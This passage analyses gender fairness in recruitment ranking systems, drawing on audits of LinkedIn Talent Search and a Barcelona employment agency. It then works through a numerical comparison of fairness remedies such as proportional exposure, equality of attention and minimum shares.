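Humans also affect the outcome. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 entries from Barcelona's public employment agency and found that the gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell attributes such outcomes to a mix of software, staff decisions and poor data. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that, on another recruitment platform, recruiters' own lists were fairer to both genders than the algorithm's, and that the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the algorithm's suggestions before searching themselves.

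LinkedIn's Talent Search, which recruiters use to find candidates, is the best-documented ranking system of this kind. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) reports the live test of LinkedIn's minimum-share algorithm, Det-Greedy. The target for each gender is its share of the candidates who match the search. The test ran for three weeks with hundreds of thousands of recruiters. The proportion of searches that met the minimum throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%, with no significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or how many candidates accepted.

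Geyik and colleagues link this to equal opportunity by treating everyone who matches the search as qualified. Hardt's criterion then requires the top of the list to include the same fraction of each gender's matching candidates. But this treats all matching candidates as equally qualified, so a ranking can meet the criterion even if the system underrates the best women among them.

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) tested the system in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They collected results for about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches and inferred gender mainly from first names, a method that agreed with their manual labels 95% of the time. For searches with nearly complete lists, they compared women's share of the top places with their share of all results. Women were underrepresented in the first 25 places in nearly every search, and the gap had almost disappeared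 by about the 100th place. Some imbalance is unavoidable near the top, since women can't hold exactly 40% of three places, but a gap remained after the researchers allowed for this.

They also repeated searches over five days. The share of women who dropped out of the top 25 or 50 between days was about 7 percentage points higher than the share of men. A recruiter who came back later in the week was therefore less likely to find the same women still near the top than the same men.

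This audit's benchmark is group share, not merit. LinkedIn's score combines how qualified someone seems with how likely they are to reply to a recruiter. Women could be scarce in the top 25 because their scores are too low, or because the scores correctly reflect some difference between the candidates. And if the women who matched a search were better than the men on average, a list that met the benchmark exactly would give them too little exposure. Behzad and colleagues provide good evidence that the top results did not match LinkedIn's stated target, but testing the proportional rule would require an independent measure of how good the candidates were.

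### What each remedy has to assume

Suppose a site has four applicants: a man and a woman with a relevance of 0.9, and a man and a woman with 0.8. The system scores the women at 0.72 and 0.64. With the standard position weights, each applicant's share of exposure is:

| Method | Man, 0.9 | Man, 0.8 | Woman, 0.9 | Woman, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, true relevance | 26.5% | 23.5% | 26.5% | 23.5% |
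| Proportional, biased scores | 29.4% | 26.1% | 23.5% | 20.9% |
| Proportional, corrected scores | 26.5% | 23.5% | 26.5% | 23.5% |
| Equality of attention | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Best first, biased scores | 39.0% | 24.6% | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| Best first, at least half women | 39.0% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 16.8% |

Correcting the scores gives the right answer here, but the site has to know the size of the bias. To estimate β from the scores alone, it must assume that the groups are equal across the pool, an assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "we are all equal". Evidence from later job performance would be better. If women who score 0.6 do as well in their jobs as men who score 0.75, the site can infer a factor of 0.8 without assuming equality. But that evidence covers only people whom employers hired, and the supervisors who rate them may have the same prejudice.

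Biega and colleagues suggest equality of attention for sites that suspect bias but can't confidently correct it. It requires no knowledge of the bias, not even which group it affects, which is an advantage when different language models favour different groups. The site has to treat good and bad applicants alike, but that does little harm in this example because the applicants are so similar. If the bias is a constant factor, equality of attention also ignores accurate information, since the ratio between the two women's scores is still correct. The site could instead give the two groups equal exposure and divide each group's share among its members in proportion to their scores. This would produce the right shares here without an estimate of β, but it again assumes that the groups are equal.

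Minimum shares work as long as the scores rank people correctly within each group and the site chooses the right share. The bias doesn't have to be a constant factor. In the example, the better woman moves up to second place, but she gets 24.6% while the better man still gets 39.0%. The site could alternate which of them comes first, giving each 31.8%. The weaker man and woman would then get 18.2% each, below the 23.5% they would get under the proportional rule.

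If the groups really differ, any remedy that assumes they are equal moves exposure away from people whose scores were accurate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which estimates each evaluator's bias from pairwise comparisons, also assumes that the groups have equal true skill. It suggests that the method can be used to reduce real differences caused by discrimination in society. This use compensates for past disadvantage rather than correcting the scores, though it may be a good aim. A site that pursues it needs to justify it by substantive equality of opportunity, because exposure in proportion to current merit would leave those differences in place.
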